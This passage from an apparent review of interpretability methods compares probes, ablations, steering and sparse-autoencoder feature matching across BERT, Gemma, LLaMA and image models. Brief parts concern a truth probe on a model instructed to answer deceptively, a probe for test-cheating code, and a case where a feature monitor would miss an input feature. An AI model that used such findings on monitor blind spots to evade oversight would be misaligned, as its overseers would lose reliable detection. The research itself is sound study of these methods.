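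They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
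| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT lost much of its accuracy when part-of-speech information was removed but none when phrase boundaries were removed, although probes could read both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much accuracy BERT lost when the property was removed (rank correlation 0.085).

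Six properties are too few to establish that what a probe can read is unrelated in general to what the network uses, and the number of deleted directions varied enormously between properties. Removing grammatical relations deleted so much of the layer that deleting random directions instead did nearly as much harm. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, so its accuracy started at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's original training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries, but only when the word it is predicting is hidden.

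A similar mismatch appears among individual units in image networks. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied AlexNet and three other classifiers in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. For each layer and image class, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by how selectively they responded to the class and how active they were on average. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Probes did best on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Ablation damage was concentrated in the group that was both highly selective and highly active. Deleting one such group in AlexNet lowered "bookcase" by almost 300 places, while many groups that supported accurate probes could be deleted with little effect.

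The type of ablation explains part of this mismatch. Hayne and colleagues set units to zero and measured the damage on images such as bookcases. A unit that is inactive for bookcases is already near zero on those images, so zeroing it changes little, even if its inactivity helps the network recognize bookcases. Raising its activation would have been a better test.

### Which parts of a truth probe change the answer?

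Even if deleting a probe's direction changes the output, the direction may combine many features that affect it to different degrees. Tiwari and colleagues separated these features for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. At layer 20, the probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

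The chosen probe's direction didn't depend on a tuning setting. Logistic regression was also accurate, but changing its penalty on large weights could replace nearly all of its 30 most important features while training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. A probe like that has no single set of features that it relies on.

The experiment had four steps:

1. Rank the SAE features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ the feature's.
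2. Rank the same features by how sensitive the output is to them. The output here is the margin M = logit(True) − logit(False), and the sensitivity is the average size of ∂M/∂zᵢ, the change in M per small change in the feature's strength zᵢ.
3. Compare the rankings. The top 16 had 2 features in common, the top 100 had 12, and the top 200 had 22. An overlap of about 12% is far above chance, but it leaves most of each list unmatched.
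4. Ablate features that rank high on both lists ("shared"), features that rank high only for the probe ("probe-only"), and random features, then count how often the answer flips.

Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own score, shifting it by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

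Several checks support the difference. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the ablations hadn't just broken it. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain the difference either, because the 16 shared features flipped twice as many answers as the 16 most aligned with the probe while accounting for less of the activation's length (5.7% against 13.9%). The order also held across five random seeds (10.5% for shared, 5.9% for probe-only and 1.0% for random features). When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The gap between shared and probe-only features is therefore real but usually much smaller than 27% against 6%.

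The flips lowered the model's accuracy on a test of 800 statements from 40.3% to 33.0%. 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so at least 70 of the 86 flips replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them lowers the margin M whether or not the statement is true. If M is 1.0 and the features contribute 1.5, removing them changes M to −0.5 and the answer to "False". The model had also originally answered "True" 710 times, so more answers could flip in that direction.

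In this study, deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction mattered. But geometry alone is not a reliable way to identify which features make it important, because a feature can point along the probe and hardly ever be active. When Tiwari and colleagues also accounted for how strongly each feature fired, 16 features were enough to flip 17.6% of answers. Only 3 of them were among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

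The main results come from one model, one layer and one SAE. The method failed on a second probe, which detected code written to cheat on tests, because the SAE's reconstruction retained only 26% of the probe's signal. Ablating features changed the probe's classification of the reconstructed activations but rarely changed its classification of the original ones.

### A readable property that steering didn't control

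People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still on paper than after one they have settled, which economists call the realization effect. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether a language model represents the difference between paper and settled losses, and whether that representation affects its choices.

They averaged the layer-18 activations of Gemma 3 4B over 756 prompts about settled outcomes and subtracted the average over matching prompts about open outcomes. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled prompt's activation lay further along the resulting direction. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

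The median change was zero for both choices at every steering strength. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing towards "open" raised it by 12. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Within a pair, differences along the direction didn't predict differences in the bets either (correlation 0.07).

Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks the meaning of the prompt without feeding into the choice of a number. That is plausible, but the steering may also have been too weak to test it. As a check, they asked the model to classify each scenario as settled or open. The strongest push towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and some of the prompts accidentally repeated the instructions. If steering barely changes the model's answers about the property itself,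 its failure to change the bets doesn't show that the bets are independent of the property. They also steered only one layer, at the last token. The null result is good evidence against using this direction to control the bets, but weaker evidence that Gemma doesn't use the information.

### Directions that do change behavior

Marks and Tegmark found truth directions with large effects. They gave LLaMA-2 models two translations labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and a third to label, and steered the activations at the end of the third. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. The effect on false statements was

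effect = (steered − original) / (score for true statements − original)

where each score is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuine ones. They calculated the reverse effect in the same way. In the table, each cell gives the effect of making false statements look true, then of making true ones look false.

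| Training data for the direction | Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

A direction learned from cities changed the model's judgments about Spanish words, so it wasn't specific to its training topic. The probes trained on cities classified the translations with similar accuracy, but in the smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B, how much the direction changed the model's judgments depended heavily on the method used to find it. Someone who had tried only logistic regression on that model could have concluded that it hardly used truth.

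A two-dimensional example shows how the best direction for reading a property can differ from the best direction for changing it. Let each activation be h = y(1, 0) + s(1, 1), where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is an unrelated feature that varies from one statement to the next. The probe w = (1, −1) is perfect because s cancels out, leaving w·h = y. Adding w to a false statement's activation flips the probe's score but also lowers s by 1. The difference of means is (2, 0), and adding that instead changes y from −1 to +1 without changing s.

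In the last row of the table, a direction learned from text that stated no facts classified truth poorly but still changed many of the model's answers. A causal effect shows that a direction matters to the output, but not that the researcher has labeled it correctly.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, reports an especially clear effect of steering in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small language model. He steered English prompts at layer 18 along the principal component that best separated English from Chinese activations. This made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random pushes of the same size. The pushes were large, at five times the average difference between the languages, but a push of three times that difference at layer 17 still gave 94.9%.

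By contrast, removing the same component in the early and middle layers left the output Chinese when the prompts were Chinese. Only removing it at the final layer switched most of the output to English. Other directions or tokens may still have carried the language, or later layers may have restored it (self-repair). So a direction can be enough to change a behavior without being necessary for it.

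A probe's accuracy is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds that a probe could read a vision–language direction in roughly the first 16 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, but intervening had the largest effect at layer 5. In some layers of one part of another model, BAGEL, a probe could read such a direction, but changing it had no effect.

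### Incomplete and unselective removal

When removing a property has no effect, the removal may have failed. *Refit the Probe* illustrates this with an activation that stores a property twice, h = (y, y). If a probe uses the first copy, deleting that copy ruins the probe, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the network. If the network uses only the first copy, its performance collapses even though the information is still there.

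Information also survived the removal of one direction in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. A new probe was nearly always as accurate as the old one. On two of the three tasks, ablating a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. But in nine of ten combinations of network and task, INLP eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing as many random directions eliminated at most 4%. Such large losses are less surprising here than they would be for something like phrase boundaries, because the networks had been trained to output the very quantity that INLP removed. Still, the contrast shows that a null result from ablating one direction can wrongly suggest that a network doesn't use the information, and the Sudoku result for HRM is open to the same doubt.

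Removing more directions may damage other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) finds that INLP also makes random changes to activations, and that two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, remove the target more precisely.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both problems using completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity, which is how well it preserves other properties. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" to describe a probe, not an intervention.) Canby and colleagues train validation probes on separate data and apply them before and after the intervention.

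Suppose the intervention should remove a property with k possible values. Ideally, the validation probe would then give every value the same probability. Let δ be the total variation distance between the probe's actual probabilities and this ideal, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences. Then

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ

If the property is grammatical number (singular or plural) and the probe still assigns 80% probability to singular, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. Some interventions are meant to switch the value instead of removing it. The ideal is then 100% probability for the new value, and completeness is 1 − δ.

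For a property that should stay the same, δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities before and after:

selectivity = 1 − δ / m

where m is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. If they move from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, δ is 0.2, m is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving everything else intact.

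Canby and colleagues tested interventions on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). These are the most reliable settings for four methods in the last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
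|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, which removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, which removes it using few directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which switches the value using INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which switches it using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

No method was reliable in every layer. AlterRep was best in the last three, and nonlinear methods were best in the first nine. More reliable interventions generally also damaged BERT's choice of verb more, so a researcher using a weak intervention could easily have missed that BERT uses the subject's number.

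INLP's low completeness may be partly due to how it was measured. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without a number, so the validation probes had not been trained on activations like the ones that removal produces. Switching "boy" to "boys" gives an activation that corresponds to a real sentence, which is a good reason to switch a property's value instead of erasing it when possible. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and reports a switching method with perfect completeness and, on most of its tests, higher reliability than AlterRep or FGSM.

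Even thorough linear removal can leave behind information that the network uses. In one run in *Refit the Probe*, INLP deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a network that tracked odd and even counts. A new linear probe then got 51.4% right, barely better than guessing, but the network lost no accuracy. It still computed its answers from that layer, so the information must have survived in a form that no linear probe could read.

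## Do sparse-autoencoder features do what their directions and activations suggest?

When researchers choose an SAE feature to ablate or steer, they rely on its direction, which is the change it makes to an activation, and on the inputs that activate it most strongly, which suggest a meaning. Neither kind of evidence comes from an intervention. In the truth-probe experiment on Gemma, a feature's alignment with the probe poorly predicted its effect on the answer. Other experiments have tested how well directions and activations predict an edit's effect, starting with features that look the same in two separately trained SAEs.

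### Matching features across training runs

If SAE features are the units a network computes with, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. To check this, researchers match the features of one SAE to those of the other. They usually compute the cosine between each feature direction in one SAE and each in the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. This cosine is called the decoder cosine because the directions belong to the decoder, the half of the SAE that rebuilds the activation.

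The one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity doesn't always match each feature to its nearest neighbor. Suppose features A and B in the first SAE have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature P in the second, and 0.7 and 0.1 with feature Q. Both are closest to P. Pairing A with P leaves B with Q, for a total of 1.0, while pairing A with Q and B with P gives 1.5, so A is matched to Q. In practice such conflicts are rare, and most features are matched to their nearest neighbor.

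Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features once by decoder direction and once by encoder vector, which determines how strongly a feature responds to a given activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The shared portion was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. When they compared nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

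Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept in one SAE might therefore still find one by training another.

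The 30% figure depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs and after longer training. Overlap was also higher in the original kind of SAE, which penalizes total feature strength, than in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features was 2% after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after training on 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same features.

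Two SAEs can also capture the same part of the activations without having matching features. Gerasimov and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that features that change from seed to seed cluster in subspaces that stay the same. For example, two SAEs might each cover a plane of activations with three directions 120 degrees apart. If one set is rotated by 60 degrees relative to the other, no direction has a match with a cosine above 0.5, but both sets can reconstruct any point in the plane.

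Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. However, their measure compares only the SAEs' weights, so it doesn't show whether two matched features have the same effect on the network.

### Removing a feature and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These models cut an image into patches and keep one activation, or token, for each patch. Li ablated a feature from every token and recorded how the model's final output changed. Li then started again from the intact activations, ablated the feature's match from another SAE, and compared the two changes:

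output error = (sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖²) / (sum of ‖δ‖²)

Here δ is the change from removing the original feature, δ′ is the change from removing its match, and the sums run over the test images. The error is 0 if the two removals have identical effects and 1 if removing the match has no effect. Li counted a removal as carrying over if the error was at most 0.25. A δ′ in the same direction as δ but half as large would just pass.

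Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched every sampled feature with one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. In the table, a strong match is a pair whose decoder and encoder cosines are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Average number of features active per token | Pairs whose removal carried over | Strong matches that failed |
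|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 208 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 281 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 226 of 2,016 |

Pairs almost never passed by chance in Li's three controls. Li trained SAEs whose directions stayed random while their encoders learned, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled which features counted as matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Li also trained SAEs on random numbers with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed.

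The success rate depends on the SAEs as well as on the image model. In a preliminary setting at layer 11 of DINOv2, SAEs with the full 6,144 features had a rate of 41%, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. The low rate at layer 6 may also be partly because the SAEs there were barely sparse, with an average of 552 features active per token.

Only strong matches passed, so similar weights were necessary in these tests. They weren't sufficient, since about 40% of the strong matches at layer 6 failed. Li also built copies of each SAE with the same decoder directions but with the encoder vectors reassigned among the features. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of 1, but no removal carried over.

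To see why, consider what a feature adds to one token, which is its strength z times its direction d. If the matched feature has strength z′ and direction d′, the squared difference between the two contributions is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′c

where c is the decoder cosine. Adding this up over all tokens and dividing by the total of z² gives what Li calls the layer error:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

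In this formula, r is the overall strength of the matched feature relative to the original, and ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across tokens. ρ is 1 if their strengths are always proportional and 0 if the features are never active on the same token.

Suppose two features are equally strong overall (r = 1) and point in nearly the same direction (c = 0.95), but one fires on dogs' heads and the other on their whole bodies, so that ρ is only 0.6. The layer error is then

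1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86

This error is far above the limit of 0.25. Making the directions identical would lower it only to 0.80, and optimally rescaling the second feature alone would lower it only to 0.68. If ρ rose to 0.95 instead, the error would fall to 0.20 and the pair would pass. The formula depends on c and ρ only through their product, so similarity in when the features fire matters as much as similarity in direction, but a decoder cosine measures only direction.

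The layer error covers only the edited layer, so it is much faster to compute than the output error. At layer 6 of DINOv2, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers. Li tested how well the layer error predicted which removals would carry over, and also tested a simpler rule that uses only the SAEs' weights. This rule predicts that a removal will carry over if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine is at least 0.71. Li had fitted both thresholds in the preliminary setting.

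The rule based on weights was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and the rule based on layer error was wrong for 23 to 34. Always predicting failure would have been wrong for 304 pairs at layer 6 and for far more in the other settings. Li devised the layer-error rule after seeing the main results, but its advantage held on new images and on a new sample of features.

These results support using geometry, as long as it includes the encoder or the activations. They also suggest that a cosine of 0.7 is too low to show that two features do the same thing, since the threshold Li fitted for directions was 0.96. Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared might therefore fail Li's test, although nobody has run it on their language-model SAEs.

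Later layers can still amplify a small difference. One pair in DINOv2 had a layer error of 0.178, well within the limit, but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it. Such cases were rare. For an edit that matters, Li recommends screening pairs by layer error and then checking the output.

Li also checked whether a feature without a good match was split among several features of the other SAE, by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to reproduce each feature's contribution. This barely helped, as at most 11 of the weak matches passed in any setting. Sharing a subspace evidently isn't enough, because two SAEs can cover the same plane and still divide an individual activation differently, so that removing one piece leaves a different remainder.

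### Choosing features that vary with a behavior

Researchers often look for a feature that tracks a behavior. They might record activations on many prompts, find the feature whose activation correlates best with the model's confidence in an answer, and then ablate or steer it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* examines whether such a correlation can predict the effect of ablating or steering the feature.

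Suppose the activations (h₁, h₂) are (1, 0) and (2, 0) on two recorded prompts, and the model's output scores are 1 and 2. The output could equal h₁, h₁ + 5h₂ or h₁ − 5h₂, because h₂ is zero on both prompts. All three formulas fit the recordings perfectly, so any correlation, probe or statistical test gives the same result for each. But if an experimenter adds 1 to h₂, the output stays the same under the first formula, rises by 5 under the second and falls by 5 under the third.

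The study's theorem generalizes this example by showing that if the average edit isn't a combination of differences between recorded activations, the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. More varied prompts reduce the problem by covering more directions. In the study's own experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions covered, partly because the researchers analyzed prompts in groups of at most 11 that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven activations can differ from one another in at most ten dimensions.

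The theorem also assumes that the network could be computing almost any smooth function. Someone who has the weights knows which function it is and can calculate how the output responds to a small change. For an output F and an activation h, the gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F changes with each number in h. If an intervention adds Δ(h) to the activation, its attribution is

α = average over prompts of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

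One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives ∇F for a prompt. Computing any feature's attribution then takes only a dot product. Attribution is exact for tiny edits and approximate for larger ones.

The study compares attribution with a prediction from a linear probe. The probe predicts the output from how far the activation extends along a feature's direction, and its slope times the size of the average edit gives the predicted effect. The gap between the probe's prediction and the attribution is exactly the sum of the first two terms below minus the third:

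- The Stein residual arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Let h be −1 or 1 equally often, and let F = h³. The best straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient 3h² is 3 at both. For a push of +1, the probe predicts a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, so this term is −2.
- The omitted-variable term arises when the edit leaves out something that normally changes together with the feature. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first neuron predicts that pushing it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the push has no effect. In a language model, the omitted part is often at another token. A probe trained on the last token can't account for an edit to an earlier one.
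- The edit–gradient covariance arises when an edit is larger on the prompts where the output is more sensitive, as can happen with ablation. Let h be 0 or 2 equally often, let F = h²/4, and let the edit set h to 0. The average edit is −1 and the probe's slope is ½, so the probe predicts −½. But when h is 2, the edit is −2 and the gradient is 1, and when h is 0, there is nothing to remove. The attribution is the average of −2 and 0, which is −1.

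We can also calculate what happens when the edit is actually made:

| Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved output, push of +1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two equal neurons, push on the unused one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation that varies in size | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the last example, the probe is right, but the attribution is twice the real effect because the ablation is too large for the gradient to approximate well. Attribution uses more information than a probe, but it still predicts the effect of an intervention without performing it, so it needs testing too.

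The researchers ablated one feature at a time in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe was right in only 17% to 35%.

The probe did worse than chance, apparently because it used only the last token, while many of the features fired only on earlier ones. For those features it predicted no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. They also tried probes on activity averaged over all tokens, which almost never predicted zero. The signs of these predictions matched those of the attributions for 46% to 66% of features in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, and for about 84% in Llama. Gradients still do better in this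 fairer comparison, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

Probes also exaggerated the size of effects. For features that an observational method had picked out, the attribution estimate was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. The effects of small steering pushes closely matched the attribution estimates.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* illustrates the problem using the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The observational method had selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353, even though this altered the activations four times as much as ablating the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer.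 In the study's standardized units, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the 23rd, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that allowed only cases where gradients did better than the observational method. The example therefore shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

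In a broader comparison, researchers tried to predict which of the selected features would have the largest effect per unit of steering in 28 combinations of a model and a task. Attribution ranked the right feature first in all 28 with pushes of one standard deviation, in 16 with pushes as large as the feature's maximum natural strength, and in only 5 at five times that strength. The observational score was right in 2 to 4 cases at each of these strengths, compared with about three expected from random guessing. Gradient-based attribution is therefore a good way to make a shortlist, but the final choice should depend on the results of steering at the intended strength, especially if it takes activations outside their normal range.

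Some observational methods perform worse than others. The researchers also chose sets of up to ten features by various methods and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than sets chosen by the more elaborate observational method, which accounts for dependence between features, in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage wasn't statistically reliable. A larger effect also isn't necessarily better, because someone trying to suppress one answer without disturbing others would also need to measure the side effects.

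### One feature in many contexts

Ablating a feature always moves the activation along the same line, but the effect on the output can differ between prompts because later layers combine the edited activation with information from the rest of the prompt.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect of removing a feature differs between contexts in Gemma-2-2B. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, at one layer. They removed each feature they studied in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring the size of the changes, they asked whether a feature's changes pointed in the same direction, lay in a space of a few dimensions, or were more widely scattered.

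They expected the answer to depend on what a feature does. Some features seem to carry information, such as the country a city is in, while others seem to support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. If a feature helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing it should lower the logit of "apple" in the first and of "car" in the second. Those two changes have a cosine of 0, even though the feature does the same thing in both prompts.

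To find features of the second kind, Hoang and colleagues looked for those active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying a sequence or applying a made-up rule. They found 239 cases across all tasks and SAEs. Only 3 had effects with a consistent direction, and 3 more had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. Another 74 were scattered or unresolved, and 159 fitted none of the categories.

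These features were still important to the model. In one task, the model saw examples in which certain trigger words went with an arbitrary label, then had to label a new list. On questions the model had originally answered correctly, ablating nine TopK features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity lowered it only to 93.6% on average. Features can therefore be important to a model even if they don't push its output in a fixed direction.

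Features associated with a city's country had more orderly effects. About 10,600 of them had enough data to classify. Between 14% and 36% of these, depending on the SAE, showed some low-dimensional pattern, but only 25 in total had one consistent direction.

These numbers probably understate how consistent features are for practical purposes, because the method counts every token in the vocabulary equally. Suppose removing a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 and also shifts 100,000 other logits by 0.01 each, in ways unrelated between prompts. The squared length of the change is then 1 + 10 = 11, of which "France" contributes only 1. The cosine between the changes on two prompts would be about 0.09, so the feature would look inconsistent even though its effect on "France" never changes. Hoang and colleagues also studied only one layer of one model, and many features fitted none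 of their categories. Their result is a good reason to test a steering vector in every type of context where it will be used, but it doesn't show that the vector's effect on one chosen answer will be erratic.

### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

A feature that fires whenever a text mentions anger does not necessarily make the model write angrily. *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), as described by Hoang and colleagues, distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. Choosing a feature by the texts that activate it can therefore miss the one that would produce the desired change. Some disappointing results with SAE steering may come from choosing the wrong kind of feature, as the paper's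 title suggests.

What activates an SAE feature can differ from what the feature does, partly because the SAE uses a separate vector for each. The encoder vector determines which activations switch the feature on, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds once it is on. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares both with the model's own token vectors. The dot product of the encoder vector with a token's input vector indicates whether that token tends to activate the feature. The dot product of the decoder direction (after the model's usual normalization) with a token's output vector indicates whether the feature makes the model more likely to produce that token. For one feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, this second dot product is highest for "your", "yours" and their equivalents in several other languages.

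Liu and Deng then counted the features whose top tokens formed a coherent group, judging by spelling, the similarity of the token vectors, and how strongly the scores favored a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two halves gave opposite results. Features that recognized particular input tokens were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Those that promoted particular output tokens were almost absent at first but made up more than half of the features in the last layer. In the Gemma models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, the two halves gave similar results.

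These predictions came from weights alone, so Liu and Deng tested them by ablation in Llama and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each feature that seemed to promote a particular token with a control feature that had no coherent group of tokens, was active at the same position, and changed the activation by the same amount. Removing the first feature changed the predicted token's logit more than removing the control in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the features that seemed to promote a token and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

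This is good evidence that a feature's direction can predict its effect when researchers also consider the weights that turn activations into output tokens. But the test was favorable, because it used the prompt on which each feature was strongest and compared the sizes of the changes without checking whether they went the predicted way. In the Gemma models, about three-quarters of features had no coherent group of output tokens, so the method makes no such prediction for them. Some of these features may work by influencing what later layers attend to.

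An SAE feature can have almost exactly the right direction and still not fire when it should. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small artificial network to compress 32 input features into eight neurons, trained SAEs on those neurons, and compared the SAE features with the known true directions. The best SAE had a direction closely aligned with each of the 22 features that the network represented well. For two of the 22, however, the SAE feature never fired when the input feature was present, even though the cosine between its direction and the true one was above 0.999.

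The network had stored some input features in pairs, at opposite ends of the same line. The SAE learned one direction for each line, and since its activations can't be negative, it could respond to only one end. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the same SAE feature as a match for both input features. A matching that kept the sign would have rejected the match at the end the SAE feature couldn't respond to. In five such pairs, Bal found input features for which ablation had no effect, yet pushing the opposite way along the SAE's direction raised them 143 to 310 times as much as it changed other features on average. A monitor that watched the SAE feature for one of these input features would never detect it, even though the SAE feature's direction could be used to turn it on.

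## What is a causal role, on the interventionist theory?

Most of the experiments so far rest on the same informal test. If changing something inside a network changes the output, that thing has a causal role. Philosophers have developed this test into a theory of causation called interventionism, which James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). The theory specifies what an experimenter has to keep fixed for the test to be fair, and it explains why passing the test can show very little.

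On Woodward's account, X causes Y in background circumstances B if some possible intervention on X would change Y in those circumstances. X and Y are variables, such as the value of a neuron and the network's answer. As Woodward explains in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), there only has to be one pair of values, x₁ and x₂, such that changing X from x₁ to x₂ changes Y. In the toy layer, unit 1 causes the output and unit 2 doesn't, however much unit 2 varies.

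A single intervention that changes nothing can't show that something is not a cause. Suppose a neuron affects the network's answer only when its value exceeds 5. Raising it from 1 to 4 does nothing, but raising it from 4 to 7 changes the answer, so the neuron is a cause of the answer.

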